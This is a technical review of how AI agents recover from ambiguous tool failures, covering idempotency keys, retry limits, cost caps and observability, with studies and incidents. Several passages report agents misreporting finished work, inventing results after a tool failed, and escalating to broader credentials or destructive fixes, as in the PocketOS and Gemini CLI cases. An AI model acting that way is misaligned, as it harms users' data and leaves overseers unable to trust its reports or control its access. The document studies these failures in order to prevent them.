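Here a is the proposed retry, including its key if it has one; o is what the agent has observed; and c is the contract, which is what the service guarantees about keys and lookups. W(o, c) is the set of possible situations, or worlds, that fit both the observation and the contract. The symbol ∨ means "or", ∧ means "and", and ∀w means "for every world w".

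A retry is justified if either the service guarantees that repeating the request with the same key won't create a second effect, or the evidence shows that the original request has ended, changed nothing and can't take effect later. An ordinary "not found" doesn't show this, because the request may be slow or the lookup may be outdated. A lookup is sufficient if it reads the service's own record of the request and distinguishes "failed" from "still running".

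If no world fits what the agent has seen, W is empty, and the formula alone would permit the retry because any statement about every member of an empty set is automatically true. Liu and colleagues require the agent to treat this contradiction as an error instead.

Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution*, are equally strict. They use probabilities only to choose among safe actions, never to permit an action that could be unsafe in some possible world. This makes sense for payments, where the agent's estimate of p would be little more than a guess. The rule would do harm for the alert to the engineer, so whoever sets up the agent should mark the actions for which a duplicate is acceptable.

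### Idempotency keys

An idempotency key is a string that identifies one intended action, such as a particular charge on a particular invoice. The service looks for the key in its records before acting. If the key is new, the service records it and carries out the request. If the key is already there, the service returns the earlier result without repeating the action. The service must check for the key and record it in one indivisible step, because otherwise it could find the key missing for two copies of a request that arrive together, and act on both.

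When a service works this way, an agent can resend the request with the same key until it gets a reply. *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) proves that this produces the effect exactly once. Every copy carries the same key, so at most one takes effect, and resending until a reply arrives ensures that at least one does.

The guarantee fails if the first request had no key or the retry uses a different one. Agents restored from a checkpoint make this mistake when they generate a new reference number, as in Zheng and colleagues' bank experiment. One remedy is to calculate the key from the request. Sah and colleagues derive it from the task, the tool and its inputs, so a restarted program that makes the same call gets the same key. But if a user wants two identical payments within one task, the service will make only one.

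Kalappurackal Mansoor, Phadke and Rana (2026), in *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures*, also include the current time period when calculating the key, so that a later identical payment isn't mistaken for a retry. But if a program restarts and recalculates the key after the period has changed, its retry gets a new key and could repeat the payment. Saving the key before sending the request avoids both problems.

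Keys also expire, after which a service may treat a retry as a new request. Keys last 24 hours under the contract in *RetryBench*, but its experiments don't test what happens afterwards.

Zhu and colleagues point out that when a service repeats its reply to a request with the same idempotency key, the reply may describe what the service did earlier without proving that the result still stands. For example, the service could confirm that it created a record that somebody has since deleted. A service that checks permission only when it accepts a request may also complete the request after a manager has withdrawn approval.

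### How a label changed one model's choice

Liu and colleagues also tested whether models pick the right key when the prompt includes a wrong one. In practice, a wrong key could appear if a tool's log contains a key from another operation. The prompt stated the original key and explained that a different key would give no protection. The researchers added one line about a second, invalid key and varied only how that line described the key. GPT-5.6 Luna made 40 decisions with each version.

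| Description of the wrong key | Retried safely with the original key | Retried with the wrong key | Left unresolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| No wrong key shown | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| "Candidate recovery key" | 10 | 11 | 19 |
| "Alternative key string" | 39 | 0 | 1 |
| "Unrelated key string (not a recommendation)" | 22 | 0 | 18 |

Its sibling models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra, retried safely in all 40 decisions with every version.

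"Recovery key" probably suggests a key made for recovering from a timeout. The cautious wording in the last row also did harm, because Luna often gave up even though it still had the right key. Results were similar with new phrasings. Three containing "recovery key" led to 27 safe retries out of 120, and three neutral ones led to 113 out of 120. The experiment ran the models with reasoning switched off and gave them a single decision, so Luna might do better if it could reason before deciding. But the harness can remove the risk by storing the key and attaching it to every retry, so that the model never has to choose a key.

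Terra's perfect score also depended on clear information. In a second experiment, Liu and colleagues offered no key and described the evidence only as "weak", without explaining the term. Terra chose to retry in 177 of 192 decisions. Both Terra and GPT-5.4 retried less often when "retry" was listed first. Liu and colleagues don't call these retries mistakes, since the prompt didn't specify what a lookup could miss. Tool descriptions this vague are common enough, though, and an agent that retries after reading one may be duplicating work.

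### Why checking can't settle every case

Li proves that checking whether a request ran before retrying it can't always work. Take a request that has no idempotency key and times out at time t₀. In one case the request never runs, and in the other it runs δ seconds after t₀. Suppose the agent always finishes the task by t₀ + T if the request never runs. Only a second request can finish the task in that case, so the agent must send one by then.

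Now let δ be longer than T + λ, where λ is the delay before new records become visible. Until the agent resends, every lookup returns the same result in both worlds. An agent that acts only on what it observes will therefore resend in both, however well it reasons. In the world where the original was slow, both requests then take effect.

The agent can avoid this problem if the service guarantees that no request takes effect more than Δ seconds after the timeout. It can then wait Δ + λ seconds and check once. Li notes that few services publish such a limit.

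To measure how much this matters, Li built Limbo, a simulation of six services for social media posts, billing, support tickets, email, a database and software deployment. It injects twelve kinds of fault, including late commits, in which a request takes effect after the agent has stopped waiting. Some lookups return stale reads, which leave out recent changes. A hidden ledger records every effect, so a double charge counts as a duplicate even if the agent refunds it. Li ran 25,930 episodes with nine models, a minimal harness and three production harnesses.

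When the service completed an action but its reply was lost, the six strongest models duplicated the action in only 0.5% of episodes, because they checked before retrying. The rate was 56% with late commits and 74% when the network delivered one request twice. In the last case, the agent received an ordinary success message, so it had no reason to look for a problem.

In a separate experiment with four models, Li compared the usual contracts, where few writes accept a key, with contracts where every write accepts one.

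| Fault | Reply to the agent | Duplicates under the usual contracts | Duplicates when every write accepts a key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action finished, reply lost | Timeout | 9% | 4% |
| Action finished, misleading error | Server error | 21% | 6% |
| Request takes effect 90 seconds after sending | Timeout | 61% | 9% |
| Half of a batch finished | Timeout | 25% | 0% |
| Network delivers the request twice | Success | 74% | 7% |

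Li changed only the services and their descriptions between the two columns. The models attached keys in 98% of episodes without a special program to do it. None of the 432 retries that reused the original key after a late commit produced a duplicate. In 56 other retries, the first request had no key, and 68% of those ended in a duplicate. Twice an agent made up a new key for the retry, for example by adding "-retry1" to the old one, and both times the action ran twice.

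Model choice still matters for late commits. Duplicate rates among the six strongest models ranged from 25% for gpt-6-astra to 72% for grok-4.7. An agent can avoid the duplicate by not resending the request, and the result was right in 99% of the 84 episodes where the agent never resent it. But if the original request had failed, not resending it would have left the work undone unless a person took over.

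A test of one decision can also miss an agent that holds back at first but retries a few steps later. In one of Liu and colleagues' supporting tests, gpt-5.6-sol left the outcome unresolved in all 128 decisions. In Limbo, where it could make up to 40 tool calls, it duplicated the action in 65% of late commits. The tasks and settings differ, so this isn't a direct comparison.

### Waiting, and asking somebody

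Waiting works well when the delay is short and known. In Limbo's tests with a fixed delay of 90 seconds, a harness that held back the retry and checked after two minutes got the right result in 99% of episodes, compared with 43% when it waited one minute. When the delay varied between 40 seconds and two hours, waiting five minutes got the right result in 67% of episodes. Waiting an hour raised this to 84% but took an average of about 50 simulated minutes per episode. With the same varying delays, agents that could use keys reached 92% in under a minute.

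Agents did poorly when left to decide how long to wait. When a request committed late, all 123 agents that waited at least a minute and then resent it created a duplicate. Nearly all were using services with slow lookups, and they waited for the documented lookup delay, counting from the error. But the delay starts only when the request takes effect, and the agents couldn't know when that was.

A lookup can even increase duplicate writes. Agents duplicated 28% of writes when they had an up-to-date lookup, 31% when the lookup was delayed and only 13% when they had none. The strongest models trusted a lookup when they had one, but without it they usually asked a simulated human operator, who could see what had really happened. Similarly, when Li's harness told gpt-6-sol that it would verify an action before any identical retry, the model asked the operator less often. Its duplicates after late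 commits rose from 50% to 71% because the harness, like the lookup, couldn't detect unfinished requests.

Some harnesses and software libraries retry failed calls automatically, before the model sees the error. In Limbo, this lowered the share of episodes with exactly one effect from 72% to 50%. Automatic retries are fine for lookups and for writes with idempotency keys, but for other writes they remove the model's chance to check whether the first call took effect.

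People who rely on an agent's final report would rarely notice a duplicate. In the main experiment, agents reported the task as completed in 90% of the 1,279 episodes that produced a duplicate. Agents were also no more careful when an action was irreversible. After an ambiguous fault, they sent an irreversible message again without checking in 9.6% of episodes and repeated a reversible action without checking in 6.3%, a difference that could be due to chance.

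### Checking before a retry

For lost replies, checking first still prevents many duplicates. Kalappurackal Mansoor and colleagues put the check in a wrapper, a layer of code around each tool call:

1. The wrapper sends the request with a key.
2. If the result is ambiguous, it waits briefly and checks whether the intended change exists.
3. If the change is there, the wrapper reports success. If not, it sends the request again with the same key.
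4. If the check can't tell, the wrapper leaves the request alone and checks again, up to a fixed limit.

The check has to cover every required detail of the result. An invoice row may exist with the amount missing, so finding the row isn't enough.

The researchers tested the wrapper in 300 simulated runs with one model, Gemini Flash-Lite. In one task the agent activated a customer's account and sent a welcome message, and in the other it recorded an invoice. At the highest fault level, the share of runs with a duplicate fell from 72% to 20% for the customer task and from 76% to 20% for the invoice task. Success on the customer task rose from 64% to 100%, even though a fifth of those runs contained a duplicate, so a run could count as a success when an action had run twice.

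The comparison favors the wrapper because the researchers told the baseline agent to retry without checking and to leave out keys, which a strong model would not necessarily do. In a separate run on the customer task, an agent that checked but never retried succeeded about 80% of the time, compared with 72% for the full wrapper and 58% for the baseline. The gap between 80% and 72% is small, but it fits Li's result that resending is the dangerous step.

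### The moment of the failure

The 46.7% recovery rate from Sah and colleagues' *UndoBench* counts only tasks that the agents could also do without a fault. Over all 2,880 pairs of runs it would be 39.0%, but that figure doesn't separate agents that couldn't do the task from agents that couldn't recover. Among agents that simply retried, 53% of runs with a fault had a duplicated effect.

Those runs lost the reply after the change had taken effect. In later tests with Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM-5.2, Sah and colleagues moved the fault to other moments. These are the recovery rates on four tasks that each involve several changes:

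| Strategy | Fault before any change | Fault partway through | Reply lost after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retry at once | 77% | 0% | 43% |
| Retry with a key | 77% | 0% | 46% |
| Check, then retry | 77% | 26% | 75% |

If a request is interrupted before it changes anything, a retry is safe and the strategies do equally well. If it is interrupted partway through, the retry runs into what the first attempt left behind. In the Git task, a lock file from the interrupted attempt blocked the next one. Checking helped only with a cloud deployment, where the agent could see that the new service already existed and go on to the next step. In the other three tasks, the check either could not detect the half-finished work or found a problem that the agent had no permitted way to repair.

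A key helps after a partial failure only if the service can continue the interrupted work. In Limbo, a batch interrupted under a key resumes where it stopped, so the duplicate rate for batches fell to zero. Sah and colleagues' keys covered single calls and could not restore a job made of several calls.

When Sah and colleagues made all twelve test services recognize keys, instead of three, recovery from lost replies with the two commercial models rose from 33% to 97%, and no duplicates remained. Of the 21 failures left among 762 trials, 17 came from empty or invalid model responses before any tool call. Better models might avoid most of those.

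Without such services, a harness can still help the model choose its next step. Zhu and colleagues compared two small sets of runs, both with a program that blocked unsafe proposals. In one set, a planner also recommended what to do next, such as checking again, waiting or continuing with unrelated work. Across 58 paired tests, models given this advice reached 30 completions that the available evidence could certify as safe, compared with 9 without it. The planner had a list of all possible delays and results in advance, which real services rarely supply. In tests without a language model, three simpler fixed strategies matched the planner, each with 28 certified completions out of 37, so clear advice seems to matter more than elaborate planning.

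### Reconciling after an outage

People face unknown outcomes too, and an outage in November 2026 produced several at once. According to Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026), a dormant software defect made the servers that connect users to its email service stop responding under heavy load. IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Apologises for Massive Global Outage and Reveals Three Factors* reports that the disruption lasted from 16:20 UTC on 12 November until 16:10 UTC the next day.

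During a Microsoft outage, a Colorado sheriff's office told people to pay jail bonds in person because staff weren't receiving the emails they needed to process online payments (Bickerton, 2026, *Microsoft Outage hits global operations*). Anyone who had already paid online would have faced the same choice as an agent that doesn't know whether its action succeeded, since paying again in person might have meant paying twice.

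The city council of Hamilton, New Zealand, ran checks before reopening its online services. On 13 November residents could pay bills at the council's counter but not online. According to Eurasia Review's *The Cloud Is Back, Who Lets The AI Act Again?*, the council kept its online services closed over the weekend, even after Microsoft had begun restoring its own, and then brought them back one by one. They were all running again by Monday afternoon, more than two days after the outage had ended. Only the council could establish what had happened to its own transactions, since Microsoft could report only that its servers worked. Eurasia Review doesn't describe the checks, so the case shows the right order of steps but not how to do the checking.

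Eurasia Review gives a hypothetical example in which a hospital's AI purchasing agent orders supplies just before its connection drops. The supplier accepts the order, but the agent's last saved state is "awaiting confirmation". Meanwhile, a staff member phones the supplier and learns that the boxes are on a truck. When the connection returns, a retry could bring a second shipment, while stopping all orders could delay supplies the hospital needs. The agent should instead reconcile its records with the supplier's by matching the order number, take the phone call into account, and confirm that the original spending approval still holds.

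An idempotency key might expire during such a long gap. A 24-hour key sent at the start of the Microsoft outage would have had ten minutes left when the disruption ended and would have expired long before Monday. There are also ways to cope without a key. For example, Brazil's National Council of Justice suspended court deadlines for both days of the outage, so lawyers who couldn't file lost little by waiting.

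Eurasia Review suggests that buyers rehearse the hospital case before they give an agent spending power. The vendor simulates an order that the supplier accepts without sending a confirmation, an employee verifies the order through another channel, and then the agent's connection comes back. The test should end with exactly one authorized purchase, and staff should be able to stop the agent from spending while it continues to read records and prepare drafts.

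## Limits on repeated attempts

Retrying a request until it succeeds can cause problems even when the agent reuses the original idempotency key, which prevents a duplicate effect. Each attempt uses the service's computing capacity, counts against any rate limit, and costs money for the model call behind it. If the service is failing because it is overloaded, more requests make things worse. The person who could fix the problem may not know about it, because the agent is still retrying.

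### How attempts add up

Suppose each attempt fails with probability f, independently of the others, and the caller stops after n attempts. Attempt k + 1 happens only if the first k attempts all failed, which has probability f^k. Adding these up gives the expected number of attempts:

1 + f + f² + ... + f^(n − 1) = (1 − f^n)/(1 − f)

Without a cap, this becomes 1/(1 − f).

| Failure rate f | Expected attempts, cap of 3 | Expected attempts, no cap | Chance of success within 3 attempts |
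|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.11 | 1.11 | 99.9% |
| 50% | 1.75 | 2 | 87.5% |
| 90% | 2.71 | 10 | 27.1% |
| 100% | 3 | Never stops | 0% |

On an ordinary day a missing cap makes almost no difference, so developers may not notice it until a service goes down completely.

Caps on attempts multiply when a request passes through several programs that each retry. If three layers make up to three attempts each, one request can turn into 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 calls to the service at the bottom. When only that service fails, with failure rate f, the expected number of calls is (1 − f^27)/(1 − f), the same as under a single cap of 27. That is 2 calls at a failure rate of 50%, 9.4 at 90%, and 27 in a complete outage.

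A developer writing on DZone describes how retries overwhelmed an inventory service that had only been slow. The service normally answered 99% of its requests within 200 milliseconds, but it slowed to about 1.2 seconds. The ordering program that called it timed out and tried three times, and another layer retried those retries, so one user's click produced between nine and 27 calls.

An agent adds another layer of retries, because the model reads the error and may call the tool again. Three attempts at this layer would turn the 27 calls into 81. tianpan.co (2026) recommends at most two or three tries in total across all layers, so if the library that sends the request already retries three times, the agent shouldn't retry at all. For writes without an idempotency key, though, the library's automatic retries should be switched off instead.

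### How retries keep a service down

The formula treats f as constant at any load, but an overloaded service fails more often as its load grows, and retries add to that load. Google's *Addressing Cascading Failures*, a chapter from its handbook on running large services, defines a cascading failure as one that grows through this kind of positive feedback.

Suppose a service can answer 1,000 requests a second and normally receives 700. Its database stalls for a minute, and every caller makes three attempts, so 2,100 requests a second arrive and pile up in a queue. When the database recovers, the service works through the queue in order, but the callers have already given up on the requests it is answering. They record failures and try again, so requests keep arriving at close to 2,100 a second, and almost no caller gets an answer in time even though the database is working again.

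A metastable failure is a bad state that sustains itself after its cause has disappeared. Amazon Web Services' *REL05-BP03 Control and limit retry calls* recommends limiting the number of retries or the total time spent on them to prevent the backlogs that lead to such failures. Once a service is stuck, somebody has to reduce the load. Google's *A Collection of Best Practices for Production Services* advises dropping a fraction of the traffic, including retries, before it reaches the overloaded system.

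### Random delays, retry budgets and circuit breakers

With exponential backoff, a caller doubles its wait after each failure, for example from 1 second to 2, 4 and then 8. But if 1,000 agents lose the same service at the same moment, they will all retry together after each wait. Adding jitter, a random element, spreads the retries out. With "full jitter", each agent waits a random time between zero and the current maximum, so when the maximum is 8 seconds, the 1,000 agents retry at about 125 a second. Brooker's *Exponential Backoff And Jitter* is the standard treatment, and according to its 2023 update, most of AWS's client libraries have the technique built in.

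Backoff spreads attempts over time, but in a long outage every caller still makes all of its attempts. A retry budget limits the total, for instance by letting retries add at most 10% to a program's ordinary requests. In the example above, at most 770 requests a second would then arrive. That is below the service's capacity of 1,000, so the queue would empty after the database recovered. A cap of three attempts per request would allow up to 2,100 requests a second, so the queue might not empty.

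A circuit breaker temporarily stops all calls to a failing service. When recent failures pass a threshold, the caller's program refuses further calls without sending them. After a pause, it lets a test request through. If the test succeeds, normal traffic resumes; otherwise, the pause starts again.

AWS's *AGENTREL07-BP02 Enable automatic recovery from agent execution failures* recommends a cap for each run and a shared counter that tracks retries across all the agents running at once. AWS calls the shared counter a circuit breaker, but it works more like a retry budget because it rejects new retries once the total is used up. Without it, 500 agents making three attempts each could send 1,500 requests to a service that is already down.

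AWS also recommends sorting failures before retrying. Waiting may help with a rate limit or a temporary outage, but the same call will keep failing if a login is rejected, an input is invalid or permission is denied. An agent can sensibly correct an invalid input and call again. A denied permission is different, because the system's owner may have intended the denial.

### Loops without a limit

Agent programs are loops by design, so a developer has to limit the loop somewhere. Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Do Not Stop*, a study published in July, searched 6,549 public agent projects written in Python for loops where this limit was missing or didn't work. Their detector, IAL-SCAN, reads the code without running it:

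1. It translates each project into a common list of elements, such as model calls, tool calls, loops, growing message histories and limits. The list includes loops that an agent framework (a library for building agents) creates behind the scenes and that don't look like loops in the project's own code.
2. It connects these elements in a graph and finds every group of steps that can lead back to itself.
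3. It keeps the cycles that call models or tools, or that make a history grow, and checks whether a limit covers the whole cycle. An exit that depends on what the model writes doesn't count as a limit.
4. A language model, GPT-5.5, discards candidates that look harmless.

The detector found 340 candidates, and the last step cut them to 74. Two of the researchers checked these by hand and confirmed 68 unbounded loops in 47 projects. Of these, 17 were retry loops, 16 were repeated tool calls, and 14 were conversations between agents with no limit on turns.

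LiteRAG's planning program calls a model repeatedly until it can read the returned plan, ignoring errors along the way, so it will loop forever if the model keeps returning badly formatted plans. A virtual assistant published by NVIDIA responds to an empty answer by adding a request for "a real output" and calling the model again, also without a limit. Other projects may have a limit in the wrong place. If a reviewing program sends work back until it passes review, capping the agent at ten turns limits each round of work but not the number of rounds.

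The 47 projects are 0.7% of those searched, but this figure doesn't measure how often agents loop endlessly in practice. The detector finds loops that could go on forever, and a confirmed loop might nearly always end after two passes because the model stops calling tools. The count also misses cases. Hou and colleagues found seven more unbounded loops when they compared IAL-SCAN with two simpler detectors. IAL-SCAN covers only eight frameworks, and it can't detect an agent that keeps acting without making progress, since nothing in the code shows this. Its final step is also unstable, keeping 68, 64 and 60 of the confirmed loops in three runs on the same candidates.

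### What runaway agents cost

Each attempt in a loop usually costs more than the last, because the harness resends the whole history to the model. If the history starts at C tokens and each failed attempt adds d tokens, n attempts use nC + d × n(n − 1)/2 input tokens. With C = 20,000 and d = 2,000, ten attempts use 290,000 tokens and fifty use 3.45 million, so five times as many attempts use about twelve times as much input. Discounts for repeated input reduce the added expense but don't eliminate it.

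*Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026) collects 63 confirmed reports, filed between 2023 and April 2026, of agents spending more than their users expected. One user lost about $2,150. Another spent $235 in four days because of a loop in Claude Code's compaction, the step that replaces a long history with a summary. Khan searched the issue trackers of popular projects for terms such as "infinite loop" and "runaway", so the catalogue is good evidence that overruns recur in independent projects, but not of how common they are. Retry loops were the most common type of cause in a wider set of 110 entries, although a second reader agreed only moderately with how Khan classified the causes.

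Frameworks often limit an agent's steps, and some developers rely on this to control spending. In Khan's tests, an agent caught in a retry loop had a budget of $0.0054. A five-iteration limit in the framework CrewAI kept the agent within budget with GPT-4o mini, at $0.0043, but let it spend $0.075, or 14 times its budget, with Claude Haiku 4.5.

Tools that tracked money did better, but they checked the total only after each call, so they overspent by up to the cost of one call. With Claude Haiku, they used 168% of the budget. Khan's program estimates each call's cost in advance and blocks the call if it would exceed the remaining budget. It never overspent, but with Claude Haiku it blocked the first call, so the agent did nothing.

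In another of these tests, CrewAI was running Llama 3.3 70B, which sometimes wrote malformed tool calls. The model's provider rejected them, CrewAI retried internally, and all ten runs crashed before the step counter reached its limit. The runs ended only because the internal retries had their own cap, so a developer who removed that cap could not have relied on the step counter to end the runs.

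Agents that share a budget can also overspend together. Khan had three agents check a shared total before calling a model. Each saw that nothing had been spent and made its call, and together they exceeded the budget in all 30 trials. Locking the total while an agent checked it and reserved its share prevented this every time. Costs are harder to estimate for models that reason before answering, because providers charge for reasoning that doesn't appear in the reply. Khan puts this reasoning at 5 to 50 times the visible output, so a spending cap for these models also needs the provider's own limit on reasoning.

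### How agents respond to broken tools

In *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (October 2026), Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues tested agents on tools that failed. Their program sits between an agent and its MCP tools, where it delays or drops some replies and replaces others with errors or wrong values. They based the mix of faults on 57,240 discussions of problems and code changes in public MCP projects. About 91% of the faults were permanent, meaning they would recur on every call until somebody repaired the tool. Public reports probably overrepresent permanent faults because they are easier to reproduce, so the experiment is a stress test and does not represent typical conditions.

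The experiment had 1,350 runs across two open-weight models (20 and 120 billion parameters), three harnesses and 25 tasks, with and without faults. Faults cut the average task completion score from 8.08 to 3.23 out of 10. The larger model did not keep a greater share of its normal score than the smaller one.

After a faulty call, the agent called a different tool next in 57% of cases, called the same tool again in 21%, and made no further calls in 22%. These figures don't cleanly measure how agents react to failure, because some faults put a wrong value into a normal-looking reply. In those cases the agent had no reason to react and may have gone on to the next step of its plan. Agents switched tools in 68% of cases in a harness that plans several calls at a time, and in 33% in each of the other two harnesses.

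In 38 of the 450 runs with faults, the agent called the same failing tool 3 to 12 times in a row. The models usually blamed the format of their request and tried small variations. In the reasoning that Iannillo and colleagues examined, the models never distinguished a permanent fault from a temporary one. After every available tool had denied access, one agent reasoned, "maybe still can try?" Stronger models may diagnose faults better, but a harness can help any model by stating in the error message when a fault is permanent.

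Step limits did little in these runs. Of the larger model's 20 unfinished runs with faults, 18 ended at the 50-minute time limit. A step counter can't end a call that never returns, because the agent never gets to its next step.

### Counting attempts at a goal

A simple safeguard against loops is to stop an agent after its third identical call. An agent can get past this limit by varying its inputs slightly or, more dangerously, by changing its method.

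Suppose an agent is trying to revive a service that has stopped responding. It restarts the service, kills the process, deletes a lock file and finally recreates the disk, losing the data. A counter of identical calls never gets past one because all four calls are different. Each method is more dangerous than the one before, and the agent recreates the disk only because the milder methods have failed. The PocketOS agent escalated similarly in a single step, going from a failed login to using a token from an unrelated file.

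A harness can avoid this by counting attempts at a goal, whatever method the agent uses. One way is to attach a check to the goal, such as whether the service responds, and have the harness run it. While the check fails, every change the agent makes to the system counts as an attempt, but reading logs doesn't. Subagents share the count, and the model can't open a new goal by itself, because it could then reset the count by renaming the old goal.

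Retries need limits on method as well as number. After a failure, the agent could try another approach without asking a person only if that approach is no harder to undo than the one that failed. If a system has refused permission, the agent shouldn't look for stronger credentials. These limits conflict with some common advice. AWS recommends substituting another tool when a call fails, and RAC, the recovery system by Perera and colleagues, does this automatically. Substitution is fine when one weather service replaces another, but an agent that swaps a restricted token for a broader one is getting around a safeguard. Banning every alternative would be too strict, though, because an agent can sometimes find a safer way forward after a refusal, as OpenAI's did.

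| Limit on | Stops | Misses |
|---|---|---|
| Calls or steps | Endless loops | A single harmful call, a call that never returns, differences in price |
| Cost | Large bills | Cheap damage, such as one request that deletes a disk |
| Time | Hung calls and slow loops | Damage done in seconds |
| State changes | Long series of edits | One very large change |
| Attempts at one goal | Repeated failures by different methods | Harm from a first attempt, calls assigned to the wrong goal |

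Limits on calls, cost and time are easy to enforce, and an agent on a live system should have all three. Limiting attempts at a goal takes more work, because someone has to define the goal and how to check whether it has been met, and a broad goal such as "upgrade the customer's server" legitimately involves many changes. Hou, Khan, Iannillo and their colleagues don't test such limits, so the argument for them is based on reasoning and on incidents like PocketOS.

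### What should happen at the limit

When an agent reaches a limit, the harness should refuse any new attempt at the goal but still let the agent read, so that it can find out what it has changed. The harness should also record the outcome of any request that received no reply as unknown.

Stopping immediately can leave a job half done, with a customer charged for a server that doesn't exist yet. The harness can avoid this by reserving part of the allowance for cleaning up. If every change needs one compensating action, an agent with a cap of 20 state changes should use at most ten for the job itself, because it may need the other ten to undo them. For longer jobs, AWS's *Agent monitoring, management and recovery* recommends dividing the work into stages, and saving and checking the result of each one, so that a late failure doesn't destroy earlier progress. The agent can then leave the system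 in a known state by returning it to the last completed stage instead of the starting point.

The harness should then report to a person which limit the agent reached, what it tried, which changes are still in effect and which outcomes are unknown. It should build this report from its own log, since the model's account may leave out failures. In one of Iannillo and colleagues' runs, an agent never managed to use the tool for looking up software interfaces, but still produced a detailed comparison of GitHub's and GitLab's interfaces from the model's memory. Framework developers haven't always given much thought to what happens when an agent reaches a limit. Khan cites a maintainer of OpenAI's Agents SDK, a toolkit for building agents, who wrote "We don't have anything amazing here right now" about runs that exceed their turn limit.

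### Work that would have succeeded

Caps also stop some agents that would have succeeded with more attempts. If each attempt independently has a 50% chance of failing, an agent limited to three attempts fails one task in eight, and without the cap it would eventually complete those tasks.

Attempts at the same call are rarely independent, however, because each failure makes it more likely that the fault is permanent. Suppose that after a first failure there is a 50% chance that the fault is permanent, and that otherwise each retry works half the time. The chance that the next attempt succeeds is then 25% after one failure, 10% after three and 3% after five. Repeating the same call soon becomes a poor use of time and money.

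Iannillo and colleagues' test runs also suggest that generous limits recover little. They first limited each run to 25 minutes and 20 planning rounds, then doubled both limits. Of the 900 runs without faults, 875 finished under the original limits. The other 25 were run again under the doubled limits, and 21 still failed to finish. Some of the 25 had originally failed because of faulty settings, so doubling the limits helped at most four runs. The tasks were fairly easy, and harder ones would probably benefit more from extra time.

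The objection is stronger when the agent learns from each failure. An agent repairing software may understand the fault better after each failed fix, so its fifth attempt can have a better chance than its first. Agents that repair cloud services do better when they can undo a failed fix and try another. This is a reason to let agents read and test freely, and to allow more attempts when each can be undone. A harness could also extend the limit when it can measure progress, for example when the number of failing tests drops from 12 to 4.

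Cautious spending caps can also block work that the budget would cover. In a trial of Khan's program with 40 small tasks and a budget of $0.05, the agent completed 22 tasks for $0.0404, and the program refused the other 18. It refused them because it sets aside the highest likely cost of each call, which was several times the actual cost. At the average cost of the completed tasks, the remaining money would have paid for about five more.

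A team can use records of successful runs to set each limit somewhat above what nearly all of them needed. If the agent saves its work and writes a report when it reaches a limit, a person can read the report and raise the limit, so a task that needed one more attempt finishes late without starting again.

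## Seeing what the agent sees and what it changed

When an agent reaches a limit, the harness needs a record of the changes made to report which are still in effect. The agent also has to be able to tell when a step has failed, so that it can avoid building on that step. Both depend on observability, a term engineers borrowed from control theory, the mathematics of steering machines and other changing systems.

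Rudolf Kálmán introduced the idea around 1960. A system is observable if somebody who watches its outputs for a limited time can work out its full internal state. In the simplest case, a list of n numbers x describes the state, a matrix A turns each state into the next one, and a matrix C picks out what appears in the output y:

x(k + 1) = A x(k) and y(k) = C x(k)

The system is observable exactly when the rows of C, CA, ..., CA^(n − 1) include n that are independent of one another.

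Suppose a queue of requests grows by the same number r every second, so its state is its length and r. If a gauge shows the length, the system is observable, because the difference between two readings is r. In matrix form, C = (1, 0) and CA = (1, 1), which are independent. If the gauge shows only r, both rows are (0, 1), and a queue of ten requests and a queue of ten million with the same r give identical readings forever. Li's proof about retries uses a similar fact, that a dead request and a slow one can give identical lookups, so no agent can tell them apart in time.

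Engineers use the word "observability" more loosely. *Autonomous Multi-modal Agents for ITOps Observability* (Siddharth, Garai and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the ability to monitor, analyze and act on telemetry, the data systems emit about themselves, to detect, resolve and prevent problems. Telemetry comes in three main kinds.

| Kind | What it is | Example from a payment service |
|---|---|---|
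| Metric | A number measured over time | 2% of requests failed in the last minute |
| Log | A time-stamped record of an event | At 14:03:07 the charge for order 4417 timed out |
| Trace | A record linking one request to every step it caused | The charge took 5 seconds, 4.8 of them spent waiting for the database |

The engineers' definition covers what a team does with its data, while Kálmán's concerns whether that data is enough to work out the system's internal state. A company can store terabytes of logs and still not have recorded the information it needs to do that.

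The agent must see the system it is changing, and people have a separate need to see what the agent did. Even a perfect log of the PocketOS agent's commands would not have shown the agent that the volume held live data, and a clear warning to the agent would not have given Crane a record of the steps that led to the deletion.

### The Gemini CLI file loss

In July 2025 a product manager, Anuraag Gupta, lost files to Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent for the terminal, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1178*. Gupta was only trying the tool out, and had asked it to rename the current folder and move the files into a new subfolder. Vanlightly, in *Remediation*, reconstructs what followed:

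1. The agent ran a command to create the new folder. The command failed, but the agent continued as if it had worked.
2. It moved the files one by one to the folder that didn't exist.
3. It listed the original folder, found no files there, and declared this stage of the work complete.

The database's entry adds that the moves overwrote all but one file. This can happen because a move command may treat a missing destination folder as a new name for the file. With three files, a, b and c, and a folder that should have been called "archive", it would go like this:

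| Command | What the agent assumed | What was on the disk |
|---|---|---|
| Create the folder "archive" | The folder exists | No folder |
| Move a to "archive" | The folder holds a | A file named "archive" with a's contents |
| Move b to "archive" | The folder holds a and b | The file has b's contents, and a is lost |
| Move c to "archive" | The folder holds a, b and c | The file has c's contents, and a and b are lost |
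| List the original folder | Empty, as expected | Empty |

When Gupta asked the agent to reverse the change, it looked for the files in a folder that had never existed. In its apology, which appears in the discussion of anuraag2601's *I watched Gemini CLI hallucinate and delete my files*, the agent guessed that the command to create the folder had "likely failed silently". The remedy depends on whether that guess is right. If the harness never passed on the error, the harness should be fixed, but if the model received an error and ignored it, a better model might have noticed.

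According to the apology, security limits also kept the agent from searching outside the project folder. If so, the agent could send files to a place it wasn't allowed to read, so it couldn't check its own work. Whoever sets up an agent should let it read wherever it can write. If the contents are secret, the harness can do the reading instead.

### Reading the state back after every write

An agent or its harness could have caught the failure by checking the real state after each change:

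1. Before the write, read the current state, and note what should change and what should stay the same.
2. Send the write and keep its reply, including any error code.
3. Read the target again with a separate request, without relying on the reply to the write.
4. Compare the two. If the state matches the plan, go on to the next change, and if it doesn't, stop making changes. If the read can't settle the matter, treat the outcome as unknown.

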